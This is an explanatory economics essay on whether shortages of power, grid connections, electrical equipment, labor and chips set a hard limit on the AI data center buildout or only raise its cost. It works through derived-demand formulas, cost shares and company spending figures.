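# Whether scarce inputs limit the AI compute buildout or only make it more expensive

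## The compute buildout and the inputs it is short of

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, and the equipment that powers and cools them. The compute buildout includes building and equipping these sites, supplying their power and producing their chips. Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US gross domestic product in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

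Growth at that pace has run into shortages of processors, memory, gas turbines, transformers, electricians and grid connections. Each is a scarce input, meaning something the buildout needs but whose supply cannot quickly grow with demand. Analysts disagree about how much the scarcity matters. A shortage is a hard limit if buyers cannot get more of the input, or a way around it, within the period considered at any price they are willing to pay. Otherwise, the buildout goes ahead, but buyers pay a price premium, which is the amount above the normal price.

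### Inside a data center

The computers stand in racks, metal cabinets a little over two meters tall. One standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in AI, and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the usual power draw of racks outside AI at around 10 kilowatts. Fans cannot remove heat from such a small space fast enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes the heat to water, and chillers outside the building expel it.

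A data center gets electricity from the grid, from generators on its premises (called on-site or behind-the-meter power), or from both. Transformers lower the voltage, switchgear distributes the current and cuts it off when there is a fault, and batteries carry the load until backup generators start. Plans for one site in Project Rainier, which serves the AI company Anthropic, include 238 diesel backup generators.

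The size of an AI data center is usually measured in gigawatts of IT capacity, meaning the power its computing equipment draws when running. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility needs 20% to 50% more power than that, because of cooling and other overheads. Stargate Abilene, a well-known data center that the developer Crusoe is building in Texas for OpenAI, needs about as much electricity as the city of Seattle. Epoch AI estimates that its construction and IT equipment will cost $32 billion, and that building it will take a few thousand construction workers around two years.

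### The order of building

Developers now choose sites largely by where they can get power. The property firm CBRE reports that a grid connection commonly takes two to four years in the main markets. Developers therefore negotiate for power while they are still choosing land, according to Area Development, a magazine on site selection. In Northern Virginia, the largest data center market in the world, the wait can be as long as seven years, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

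Developers also need permits for land use and for emissions from any generators. US law imposes heavy permitting requirements on facilities that emit more than 100 tons of pollutants a year. Epoch AI notes that about a gigawatt of diesel generators could reach that threshold in a few hours, which in practice limits diesel to backup power.

Developers have to order electrical equipment long before there is a building to put it in because of its long lead time, the wait between order and delivery. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, drawing on a 2026 cost guide from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, gives lead times of 68 to 113 weeks for one common type of transformer, 60 to 100 weeks for generators and 38 to 63 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear. Gas turbines take longer still. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview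 with the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel says that a big part of Google's 2026 spending goes on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, and another part on data centers for 2027. Google's purchase commitments for future years were $924 billion at the end of September 2026.

Contractors then prepare the ground and put up the shell, and electricians and pipefitters follow. Construction Executive reports that electrical work is roughly half of what the trade calls the pad-ready scope, so the industry's worker shortage is increasingly a shortage of electricians. Oxford Economics expects labor shortages and cost pressures in US construction to last the rest of the decade.

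The servers come last. They are the most expensive part of the site and lose value fastest, so a company that owns them wants them running immediately. Microsoft told investors in mid-2026 that over the previous year it had nearly halved the time between the arrival of new GPUs and their first use in its largest regions.

The largest sites take less than two years to go from empty land to operation. Getting a grid connection in a main market takes at least as long, and often much longer, so a builder who relies on the grid alone can finish the data halls before the power arrives. Abilene avoids this by starting on gas generators at the site and drawing on the grid later.

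### The scale in dollars and gigawatts

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft account for much of the spending. Their combined capital expenditure exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their guidance for the full year totals $720 billion to $740 billion: about $220 billion from Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion from Google, $170 billion from Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion from Meta. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). All four expect to spend more in 2027, though the spending has already turned free cash flow negative at three of them.

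Most, but not all, of this money is for AI. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Amazon's figure also covers robots and satellites. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year.

Spending can fall behind a company's forecast. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). It also cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering data center capacity.

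*AI energy use*, by Epoch AI, estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025. The capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Patel expects the United States alone to add roughly 20 gigawatts of IT capacity in 2026. That is high compared with Epoch AI's late-2025 forecast that American AI data centers would need 20 to 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027. The gap may come partly from different definitions of an AI data center, and such totals are accurate only to within perhaps a factor of two. Microsoft's figures for its own capacity are firmer. It reports adding a gigawatt between April and June 2026 and expects to roughly double its capacity in two years.

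### What a gigawatt costs

Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the research firm Bernstein estimates the cost of building one gigawatt at around $35 billion. Nvidia's estimate is $50 to 60 billion, and Bernstein attributes the higher figure to more expensive future chips. At Bernstein's price, the four companies' 2026 budgets would pay for about 20 gigawatts if all the money went to AI sites and none of it was for later years.

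An input's cost share is the fraction of the total cost spent on it. Bernstein puts computing hardware at 58% of the cost of building a data center, including 39% for GPUs alone, and electrical and mechanical systems at close to a third. Transformers make up about 5% of the total, and generators and turbines about 6%. Cushman & Wakefield puts land at 7% of the cost of a site without its chips, or about 3% with them.

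The estimate for on-site labor is rougher. Epoch AI counted around 3,000 workers at Abilene in July 2025, and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed the SemiAnalysis founder, put the peak at 5,000. If each worker costs $200,000 a year with overtime and overheads, two years of work comes to between $1.2 billion and $2 billion, or 4 to 6% of the $32 billion total. This excludes factory wages, which are already part of the equipment's price.

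The shares change when costs are expressed per year, because servers last about six years and buildings last for decades. In its cost model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI assigns an annual cost of 24 cents to each dollar spent on servers and 13 cents to each dollar spent on the facility. Its assumptions about electricity (8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, with the equipment running at 71% of capacity) imply a power bill of about $0.6 billion a year. The right-hand column below applies those rates to Bernstein's construction costs.

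| Input | Share of the cost of building | Share of the yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, chips and networking | 58% | about 65% |
| Electrical and mechanical equipment, building materials | about 34% | about 20% |
| Construction labor | about 5% | about 3% |
| Land and approvals | about 3% | about 2% |
| Electricity | – | 7–8% |

Maintenance, taxes and staff make up the small remainder. The electricity row is the least certain. Bernstein assumes 15 cents per kilowatt-hour and estimates $1.3 billion a year, which would raise electricity's share to about 15%. Patel puts the share at 10 to 15%. The companies' accounts support the large share for servers. Google spent about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter on servers and networking. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a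 report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

### Elasticity, and two ways to ration

Elasticity measures how strongly people respond to a change in price. If the price of strawberries rises by 10% and shoppers buy 15% fewer, the demand elasticity is 1.5, the percentage fall in the quantity bought for each 1% rise in price. The supply elasticity is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied for each 1% rise in price. It is close to zero this week, because growers have only what is ripe, but it is large over a year or two, because they can plant more. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily shoppers switch to another fruit, such as raspberries, as strawberries become relatively more expensive. It is zero for someone whose recipe allows no other fruit.

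All three apply to the buildout. AI companies may buy less computing capacity when it costs more, turbine makers may add factories, and a builder who cannot get a turbine may run the site on ship engines. Time matters as much here as it does for the strawberries, so saying that an input limits the buildout means little unless the period is specified.

When buyers want more of something than there is, sellers can ration it by price or by making buyers wait. The rental market for GPUs rations by price, with sellers charging more until enough buyers give up. Patel puts the cost of running an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, at $1.40 an hour over five years, and reports that AI companies have signed contracts at up to $2.40. As older contracts run out, the chips go to whoever will pay most.

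Under rationing by waiting, a buyer's place in a queue determines when they are supplied. Most grid connections work this way. The utility charges a regulated price and takes applicants roughly in order, so offering twice the price does not move anyone forward. Buyers can sometimes pay for an alternative that avoids the queue. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, faced a long wait for grid power in Memphis and rented mobile gas generators. CSIS notes that these cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant on the grid.

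Heavy electrical equipment falls in between. According to Cushman & Wakefield, switchgear prices rose 60% and transformer prices 29% between December 2021 and early 2026. Buyers still wait many months for delivery.

### The two positions

One view is that shortages cap the buildout, because more spending cannot bring capacity online faster than the scarcest input allows. CSIS takes this view of electricity, calling it "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Fortune (2025) reports a warning from Goldman Sachs that the power grid could severely restrict the industry's growth.

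The other position is that shortages raise costs but buyers can afford them, because most of the scarce inputs cost little compared with the chips and the value of what the chips produce. Ho, Edelman, You and Denain of Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. Patel says that even doubling power costs would add only about ten cents to the hourly cost of an H100.

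Patel does not take this view of every input. He calls chips the biggest bottleneck and labor "a humongous constraint", though he expects higher wages, workers from abroad and factory-built sections to ease the labor constraint in time.

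## How far a dearer input reduces the amount of compute built

Builders want transformers and electricians only because they want data centers, so their demand for both depends on the demand for computing capacity. Economists call this derived demand. Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), illustrated it with plasterers, whose wages were such a small part of the cost of a house that even a 50% rise would add very little to the total and put off few buyers.

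Marshall gave four conditions under which a shortage of one input can raise its price a lot. Builders must have no good substitute at a moderate price. Buyers of the finished product must be reluctant to go without it when its price rises. The input must be a small part of the total cost. The other suppliers must be ready to accept much lower prices when less gets built, because that leaves more money for the scarce input. Under these conditions, an input can become very expensive before builders cut back much, as expected by people who think shortages only raise the cost of the buildout.

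### The formula

The economist John Hicks turned Marshall's conditions into a formula in 1932. Chirinko and Mallick (2006), in *The Elasticity of Derived Demand, Factor Substitution and Product Demand*, give a simpler version for the case where the other inputs are in elastic supply, meaning that builders can buy more of them without pushing up their prices. It needs three numbers: the input's cost share (s), the elasticity of substitution between it and the other inputs (σ), and the demand elasticity for compute (η). The elasticity of demand for the input is then

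(1 − s)σ + sη

This is the percentage by which purchases of the input fall when its price rises by 1%.

The term sη comes from customers buying less compute. If the input makes up 3% of the cost of compute, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by 0.03%. Builders pass the increase on, customers buy 0.03 × η percent less compute, and builders need that much less of every input.

The term (1 − s)σ comes from builders replacing the input with something else. They respond to the rise in its price relative to the cost of compute as a whole. A 1% rise in the input's price also raises that cost slightly, so the relative increase is (1 − s)%, a little under 1%. For each 1% of relative increase, builders use σ% less of the input in each unit of compute.

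Only the customers' response reduces the amount of compute built. Replacement lets builders avoid the expensive input and build almost as much as before.

Construction labor makes up roughly 3% of the yearly cost of a data center. If builders cannot replace it at all, so that σ is zero, and η is 1.5, the formula gives 0.045. Doubling the price of labor then makes compute 3% more expensive, and builders build about 4% less of it. For an input with a 30% share, the same doubling makes compute 30% more expensive, and the amount built falls by about a third.

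The formula is exact only for small price changes, and a doubling is a large one. Hicks treated the cost share as constant, but Chirinko and Mallick show that it changes whenever σ differs from one. In the 30% example, the input's share of the cost rises to 46%, and the amount built falls by 33%. If the share had stayed at 30%, the amount built would have fallen by 27%. Marshall warned that derived demand curves have little practical value far from the market's starting point.

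Price increases for several small inputs can also add up. Generators and turbines make up 6% of building costs and transformers 5%. Bernstein estimates another 4% for backup batteries and their electronics, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. With η at 1.5 and no substitutes, doubling the price of transformers alone reduces compute by about 7%, and doubling all three prices reduces it by 19%. Actual increases have been smaller. The 29% rise in transformer prices since late 2021 accounts for only a little over 1% of the cost of a site.

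η is the least certain number here. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026), a model of AI's future power use, assumes values between 0.2 and 0.7, on the grounds that electricity and compute are a small part of the value of AI services. Marshall's condition about small shares also applies here, because compute is itself an input to those services. At these values, doubling the price of an input with a 3% cost share reduces the amount of compute built by at most 2%. If the input has a 30% share, the reduction is 5% to 17%.

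That range is based on studies of other internet services, and direct evidence is poor. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tries to measure how price affects the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in each request, but its estimates are positive or negative depending on the statistical method. Coding agents' use rose from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while the price for a given quality fell. But better models also attract more complex work, so lower prices may explain only part of the increase.

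### When a small share does not help the seller

Marshall thought that a small cost share always makes demand for an input less sensitive to its price, but Hicks found an exception. A small share has this effect only if η is larger than σ, as Chirinko and Mallick note and Peirson (1988) explains at length in *The Importance of Being Unimportant*. If σ is larger, a small share makes demand more sensitive. With σ at 2 and η at 0.5, for example, the elasticity of demand is 1.96 for an input with a 3% share and 1.55 for one with a 30% share. When the input with the larger share becomes more expensive, it raises the cost of the whole product more, so its relative price rises less and builders have less reason to switch.

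Hicks's exception applies to a turbine maker if builders can easily use other kinds of generator. Turbines are a small part of a site's cost, but the maker still cannot double its price, because customers would buy engines or fuel cells instead. The amount of compute built would hardly change either way. The exception therefore limits what sellers of a replaceable input can charge, and it does not harm builders.

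The simple formula also assumes that the prices of the other inputs stay fixed, which may not hold. Nvidia could cut its prices if enough customers could no longer afford to power its chips, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), and its gross margin of 70% to 75% leaves plenty of room to do so. Hicks's full formula accounts for such price changes through the supply elasticity of the other inputs. If that supply elasticity is 1, the elasticity of demand for the scarce input in the 3% example drops from 0.045 to 0.018. The buildout then loses less than half as much compute, and the other suppliers bear part of the cost.

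### The arithmetic on power

Patel calculated in March 2026 that doubling the price of power would add ten cents to the $1.40 an hour that an H100 costs, which would make power about 7% of the total. Epoch AI's cost model, which puts the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion, implies the same share. Epoch AI's article on the Iran war puts energy costs at about $1,000 a year per H100, or 11 cents an hour.

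Patel concludes that builders can tolerate power plants costing $3,500 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,500 for efficient gas turbine plants, because the difference adds only a few cents an hour to the cost of a GPU. Epoch AI's figures support this estimate. At the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in its model, $1,000 a year per H100 buys a steady supply of about 1.4 kilowatts, so the more expensive plant costs roughly $2,800 extra per H100. At Epoch AI's yearly charge of 13 cents per dollar for long-lived facilities, that adds about four cents an hour.

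The 7% is less certain. Power's share of the total would be smaller if chips last less than the five years Patel assumes. In Epoch AI's model, replacing servers after only three years raises the yearly cost to $13 billion, of which electricity is less than 5%. Other estimates of power's share are higher. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects a power bill of $1.3 billion a year and hardware depreciation of six times as much. That makes power 14% of the two combined. Elsewhere in the interview, Patel himself gives a range of 10% to 15%, and he thinks power's share could reach 30% if AI companies switch to custom chips and Nvidia's margins shrink. Cheaper chips would therefore make the buildout much more sensitive to the price of power.

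Even a 7% share matters if η is as high as 1.5, because doubling the price of power would cut the amount of compute by about 10%. Patel dismisses the extra ten cents because better models keep raising the value of an hour on the chip. He may well be right about that, but it only means that demand is growing, and the buildout could still be smaller than it would have been with cheap power.

There is a better argument for his conclusion. If chip supply sets the amount of compute, AI companies are already paying up to $2.40 for an hour of compute that costs $1.40 to provide. Another ten cents an hour for power would reduce the provider's margin but wouldn't lead anyone to leave a chip idle.

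### Paying to open a year sooner

In *EFLOPS >> MWs* (2025), the economic consulting firm Charles River Associates (CRA) calculates that if generating capacity costs $2,000 per kilowatt, a large operator would need to save $450 per kilowatt to justify opening a data center a year later. Conversely, CRA says the operator would pay almost 25% more for energy to open a year sooner. The exact figure is 22.5% of the cost of the power plant, not of the price of electricity.

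CRA assumes a data center costs $12 million per megawatt to build and another $1 million per megawatt a year to keep up to date. Epoch AI estimates $44 million per megawatt for the largest AI sites, including $14 million for everything except computing hardware. CRA's figure therefore seems to leave out the chips, and $1 million a year would be far too little to replace them. With the chips included, waiting would cost more and the operator would pay a larger premium.

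CRA's assumption that a data center will earn a 30% return on equity may push the result the other way. CRA uses that figure because it is typical of the large technology companies as a whole, but those companies also own established software businesses, and a new AI site may earn less. CRA gives no discount rate or asset life, so nobody else can reproduce the $450.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, uses a more detailed model of a 100-megawatt American site, chips included, that is worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late costs the owner $543 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. The owner should therefore be willing to pay slightly more than double for power to open a year sooner, a far larger premium than CRA's. At sites that start on their own generators,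 doubling the cost of turbines costs the owner only $168 million.

A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue, since the site still earns the money later. The delay may also tie up little capital, because the chips come last. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that their model's trends are more reliable than any single figure.

Buyers' own statements fall between the two calculations. In a survey by the accounting firm KPMG, described in Bisnow's *‘Grow At All Costs’*, more than half of data center developers and large tenants said they would pay up to 50% more for electricity, and 14% said they would pay up to double for low-carbon power. Respondents didn't have to act on their answers, so the survey may overstate what they would actually pay.

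### When the budget is fixed

If a company has fixed its budget for the year, a 10% rise in costs means it can build about 9% less, because 1 divided by 1.1 is 0.91. This is equivalent to an η of exactly 1, however much customers would have paid for the missing compute. For the four largest companies, whose 2026 budgets would pay for about 20 gigawatts at most, the loss is almost two gigawatts.

The effect of a higher price also depends on which budget it falls under. Electricity is a running cost, so a higher price for it doesn't reduce what a construction budget can buy. A power plant does come out of the construction budget if the company buys it. The extra $2,000 per kilowatt adds only a few cents to Patel's hourly cost, but it adds at least $2 billion to the cost of building a gigawatt. That is about 6% of Bernstein's $35 billion, so a fixed budget would buy about 5% less capacity.

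For a company that rents its compute, the budget has to cover all the yearly costs. The table below shows how much less compute companies build or rent when one input doubles in price and nothing can replace it.

| Input | Share of yearly cost | η = 0.5 | Fixed budget (η = 1) | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction labor | 3% | 1% less | 3% less | 4% less |
| Electricity, low estimate | 7% | 3% less | 7% less | 10% less |
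| Electricity, high estimate | 15% | 7% less | 13% less | 19% less |
| Electricity, if chip margins shrink | 30% | 12% less | 23% less | 33% less |
| Servers, chips and networking | 65% | 22% less | 39% less | 53% less |

Some companies would cut more than others. Epoch AI notes that cloud companies have lower margins than Nvidia and that some of the smaller ones reportedly have shaky finances, so a 10% to 20% increase in total costs could be enough to end some projects. Larger companies can raise their budgets the following year, so the fixed-budget case applies to them only until then.

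### What the arithmetic assumes about supply

All these calculations assume that a buyer who offers more money gets the input, which is often untrue of grid power. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026), a report from Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that agree to supply, say, 500 megawatts in 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because the transformers and circuit breakers for the connection aren't available sooner. Some developers have made billion-dollar commitments, and the utilities often face no penalty for the delay.

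Many of these developers pay extra for on-site power, so for them the shortage again becomes a higher price and the arithmetic applies. It does not apply where there is no such alternative. Marshall introduced his plasterers by supposing that they were on strike. He wrote that if nobody else can do the work, a shortage of plasterers reduces the amount of building in proportion, however small a share of a house's cost their wages are.

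## When a higher price brings no extra supply

The derived-demand formula describes only how buyers respond. How much compute gets built also depends on suppliers. In Marshall's example of a building trade without plasterers, the supply elasticity (ε) is zero.

### From extra demand to extra capacity

Suppose that, at today's prices, customers want a% more compute. Builders then need more of the scarce input, and its price rises by p%. Other inputs are again in elastic supply. The growth in capacity follows in four steps:

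1. As in the derived-demand formula, the higher price leads customers to buy sηp% less compute, so capacity grows by (a − sηp)%.
2. Builders also replace some of the input, so in total they need (a − sηp − (1 − s)σp)% more of it.
3. Suppliers offer εp% more. The price settles where this equals what builders need, so p = a / (ε + (1 − s)σ + sη).
4. With this value of p in the first step, capacity grows by a% multiplied by

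(ε + (1 − s)σ) / (ε + (1 − s)σ + sη)

This fraction is the share of a small rise in demand that becomes extra capacity. The numerator contains the two ways to build more: getting more of the input or using less of it in each data center. The remaining term, sη, comes from customers who buy less because compute costs more.

If an input makes up 3% of the cost of compute and the elasticity of demand for compute (η) is 1.5, sη is only 0.045. With a supply elasticity of 0.3, 87% of the extra demand then becomes capacity, even if nothing can replace the input. But if the input's supply doesn't respond to price (ε = 0) and nothing can replace it (σ = 0), none of the extra demand becomes capacity, whatever the cost share.

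### What happens when demand doubles

Like the derived-demand formula, this one holds only for small changes, so a doubling of demand needs an exact solution. Assume again that s is 3%, σ is zero and η is 1.5.

If the input's price becomes m times what it was, the cost of a unit of compute goes from 1 to 0.97 + 0.03m. Customers then buy 2 × (0.97 + 0.03m)^−1.5 times as much compute as before. Builders need the input in the same proportion, and suppliers provide m^ε times as much as before. The price is therefore the value of m that solves

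m^ε = 2 × (0.97 + 0.03m)^−1.5

| Supply elasticity (ε) | Increase in capacity | Input's new price | Increase in the cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.9 times the old | 3% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 5.4 times the old | 13% |
| 0 | none | 21 times the old | 59% |

At a supply elasticity of 1, the shortage is a minor problem. At 0.3, it eliminates a third of the extra capacity, which is more than the small-change formula gives, mainly because the input's share of the cost rises from 3% to 14%. At zero, the price has to rise until it eliminates all the extra demand. A small cost share therefore does not rule out a hard limit, but it does mean that the price must rise very far before customers give up.

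The value of η is very uncertain, but it makes no difference to capacity in the last row. If η were 0.5, the input's price would rise about 101-fold, and builders would still add no extra capacity.

Such prices are unlikely to last, because almost any alternative would be cheaper. Suppose supply is still fixed but σ is 0.5 at all prices, so builders can partly replace the input. The same doubling of demand then raises capacity by 85% and the input's price 3.6-fold, and builders use a little over half as much of the input per unit of compute. The input therefore sets a hard limit only if suppliers cannot provide more of it and builders cannot use less of it per unit of compute.

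### Outbidding other users

When an input's total supply is fixed, AI companies can still get more of it by taking it from other users. How easily they can do this depends on AI's share of use (θ) and the demand elasticity of all other users (e).

If the price rises by 1%, suppliers provide ε% more. Other users, who take a fraction 1 − θ of the total, cut their purchases by e%, and this frees (1 − θ)e% of the total. AI companies can buy both amounts. Since they started with only a fraction θ of the total, their own supply grows by

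(ε + (1 − θ)e) / θ

percent. This is the supply elasticity that AI companies face, and it replaces ε in the earlier formula when other industries use the same input. Take ε at 0.3 and e at 0.5. If the buildout uses 10% of the input, AI companies face an elasticity of 7.5, and 60% of the extra units they get come from other users. If it uses 50%, the elasticity is 1.1.

The next table repeats the doubling of demand with these values. AI's share is the share before demand doubles.

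| AI's share of use | Increase in capacity | Input's new price | Other users' purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 1.14 times the old | 6% lower |
| 50% | 89% | 2.3 times the old | 34% lower |
| 100% | 66% | 5.4 times the old | – |

When an AI buildout uses only a small share of an input's supply, it can double in size almost as if there were no shortage. This advantage disappears as the buildout grows, and it doesn't exist for inputs that only AI companies use, such as the most advanced AI processors.

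*AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) models the same contest for electricity in Texas. Data centers start with 8 of the state's 63 gigawatts, and the amount they would use at the original price grows by 6 gigawatts a year. If nobody builds another power plant, the wholesale price doubles in about ten years. With other users' demand growing by 3% a year, the paper's equations imply that by then data centers would use about 40 gigawatts and other users would have cut back from 55 to about 23.

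Much of that result comes from the assumptions that other users stop buying power entirely at $70 per megawatt-hour and that data centers keep buying until $150. The model also assumes that anyone can buy power at the market price, while a real data center must first wait for a grid connection.

### Scarcity rent

When the price of a scarce input rises, suppliers receive the higher price on every unit, including those they would have sold at the old price. Any income above the minimum they would have accepted is scarcity rent. If the supply elasticity ε is constant, rent makes up 1/(1 + ε) of the additional spending on the input. That share is 50% at an elasticity of 1, 77% at 0.3 and 100% at zero.

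In the H100 rental market, for example, a chip that costs its owner $1.40 an hour can rent for $2.40, and most of the difference is scarcity rent.

The rent may help to end the shortage, depending on who receives it. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, SemiAnalysis, 2026) reports that AI demand has lifted profit margins above 20% at the electrical equipment makers Vertiv and Schneider. These companies can invest the money in factories.

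Grid connections have regulated prices, and most of the rent goes to whoever already has one. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a growing business in selling or leasing land with a connection in place. A buyer can open a data center sooner, but the seller can't use the profit to add grid capacity.

### Why supply responds late

Few inputs have a supply elasticity of zero for long. Within a few months, suppliers can add shifts and overtime. Over several years, they can train workers and expand plants, and new companies can enter. The three rows of the first table could therefore describe the same input at different times. The input could be a hard limit now and carry a modest price premium five years later.

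Expanding production of electrical equipment can take two to three years, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Hitachi Energy announced a new plant in Virginia in September 2025 and does not expect it to operate until 2028. A factory may also have to wait for its own suppliers. One part of large transformers, the tap-changer bushing, now takes three to five years to arrive, so a transformer maker with spare workers and floor space still cannot ship more. New suppliers can enter the market faster. The analysts say Chinese manufacturers are already relieving some of the shortage of transformers and circuit breakers, though few American customers admit to buying from them.

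Suppliers also have to believe demand will last before they add capacity. A turbine or transformer plant takes many years to pay for itself, and the high prices may be gone before it opens. Owners who expect a bust may prefer to run their existing plants full, with a long queue and high prices, rather than build new ones. Even a large price rise then brings little investment.

Buyers can take on part of this risk by paying in advance. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that deposits of 10% to 15% are now standard for a place in the queue for on-site power equipment. If one customer drops out, the next takes the slot, so the maker is protected against a single failed project but not against a bust in which most of the queue drops out.

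In Crosier and colleagues' model, a company that already owns power plants may stop building more even while demand is rising. Each new plant lowers the market price, which reduces the company's earnings from the plants it already owns. This argument is weaker where new companies can enter the market, because they have no existing revenue to protect.

The paper also cites PJM, a grid operator that serves 13 states and pays power plants in advance to be available. PJM's demand forecast for 2028–29 rose by about 2 gigawatts, but its July 2026 auction for that year attracted only about half a gigawatt of new capacity. Fear of a bust may partly explain the shortfall. But the paper also puts lead times for new gas turbines at five to seven years, so any ordered after the auction would have arrived too late for 2028–29 anyway.

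### Signs of a hard limit

The best test of whether an input limits the buildout is to compare its price with deliveries. If the price rises but deliveries stay flat, the input is a hard limit for as long as that lasts. If deliveries rise too, the scarcity is only making the buildout more expensive. Good delivery data are rare, so analysts rely on three indirect signs: sold-out order books, unspent budgets and delayed openings.

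A sold-out order book means buyers want more than the seller can deliver at the current price. Amazon's chief executive has said that the capacity of its cloud business, AWS, is largely sold out for 2027 and that customers have bought a good part of 2028's, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. The statement does not cover EC2, Amazon's general server rental service. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have filled three to four years of production on their main equipment lines.

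Neither case proves a hard limit. A supplier with a full order book may still be increasing output fast, and AWS is adding capacity every quarter. But a full order book hurts companies that cannot pay a deposit or plan years ahead, because a late bid gets them nothing.

Unspent budgets are stronger evidence. A company that faces only higher prices spends its whole budget and gets less for it. If a company still wants to buy but has money left over, something other than money is limiting its purchases.

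Data centers often open late, but for many different reasons. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius 100 megawatts by the end of 2025 and had delivered roughly 25 by mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that late equipment accounted for two months of the delay and that installation took longer than planned. But DataOne had no track record of building data centers in the United States and had allowed four months for the first 50 megawatts. That work took ten or eleven months, which is still fast for the industry.

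A New Mexico site for Oracle comes closer to a hard limit. Oracle switched from gas turbines to fuel cells when the turbines ran into trouble with emissions permits, but the fuel cells need gas too. The state refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and the pipeline company told federal regulators that no other route was workable. Oracle said in June 2026 that it would deliver the site in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect 2029. Spending more might have secured a different site, but it could not have opened this one on time.

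Sometimes the obstacle is as small as a dispute over power poles. Electrical work for a data center owned by the Australian company NextDC stopped because Melbourne residents objected to 15-meter poles. Radar Digital's *NextDC reduces revenue forecast by A$ 140 million after electrical delay* (2026) reports that the company also suspended new projects.

### Microsoft's unspent $5 billion

Microsoft cut $5 billion from its 2026 spending plan in October, the clearest case of an unspent budget. It did so because of late deliveries from other companies rather than weak demand. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, said that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

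金融界's *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元* (2026) reports that the late capacity consists of contracts for GPU computing that have slipped into the first half of 2027. Microsoft has therefore postponed the spending rather than cancelled it, and the amount is only about 3% of the year's budget. For that 3%, the shortage was a hard limit for at least a few months.

Microsoft has not said which input its suppliers lacked, and some may have managed their projects badly. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that the company is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI cloud firms. One of these firms, IREN, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized revenue into 2027.

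In the same forecast, Hood expects spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because of the late deliveries and partly because memory and storage cost more, according to 钛媒体's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长，全年资本支出约为1700亿美元*. Microsoft is thus paying more for these components while it waits for capacity that it cannot yet buy.

None of the other three large companies lowered its forecast that month. In January, the combined 2026 guidance of all four was a little over $640 billion, according to Fitzgerald, well below October's total. Shortages have evidently not stopped these companies from spending more than they first planned, though part of the increase paid for higher prices rather than more capacity.

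### How much capacity is late

The most widely quoted estimate of data center delays comes from the research firm Sightline Climate. In its February report, *Data center outlook*, Wang (2026) counted 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, with a total capacity of 190 gigawatts. About 140 of them, totaling at least 16 gigawatts, were due to open in 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. The other 11 gigawatts had made no visible progress, although a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Wang concluded that 30% to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would probably be late.

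That range is a judgment based partly on the previous year, when 26% of expected capacity was delayed. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world’s data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that Sightline's explanations include power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. A quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get electricity.

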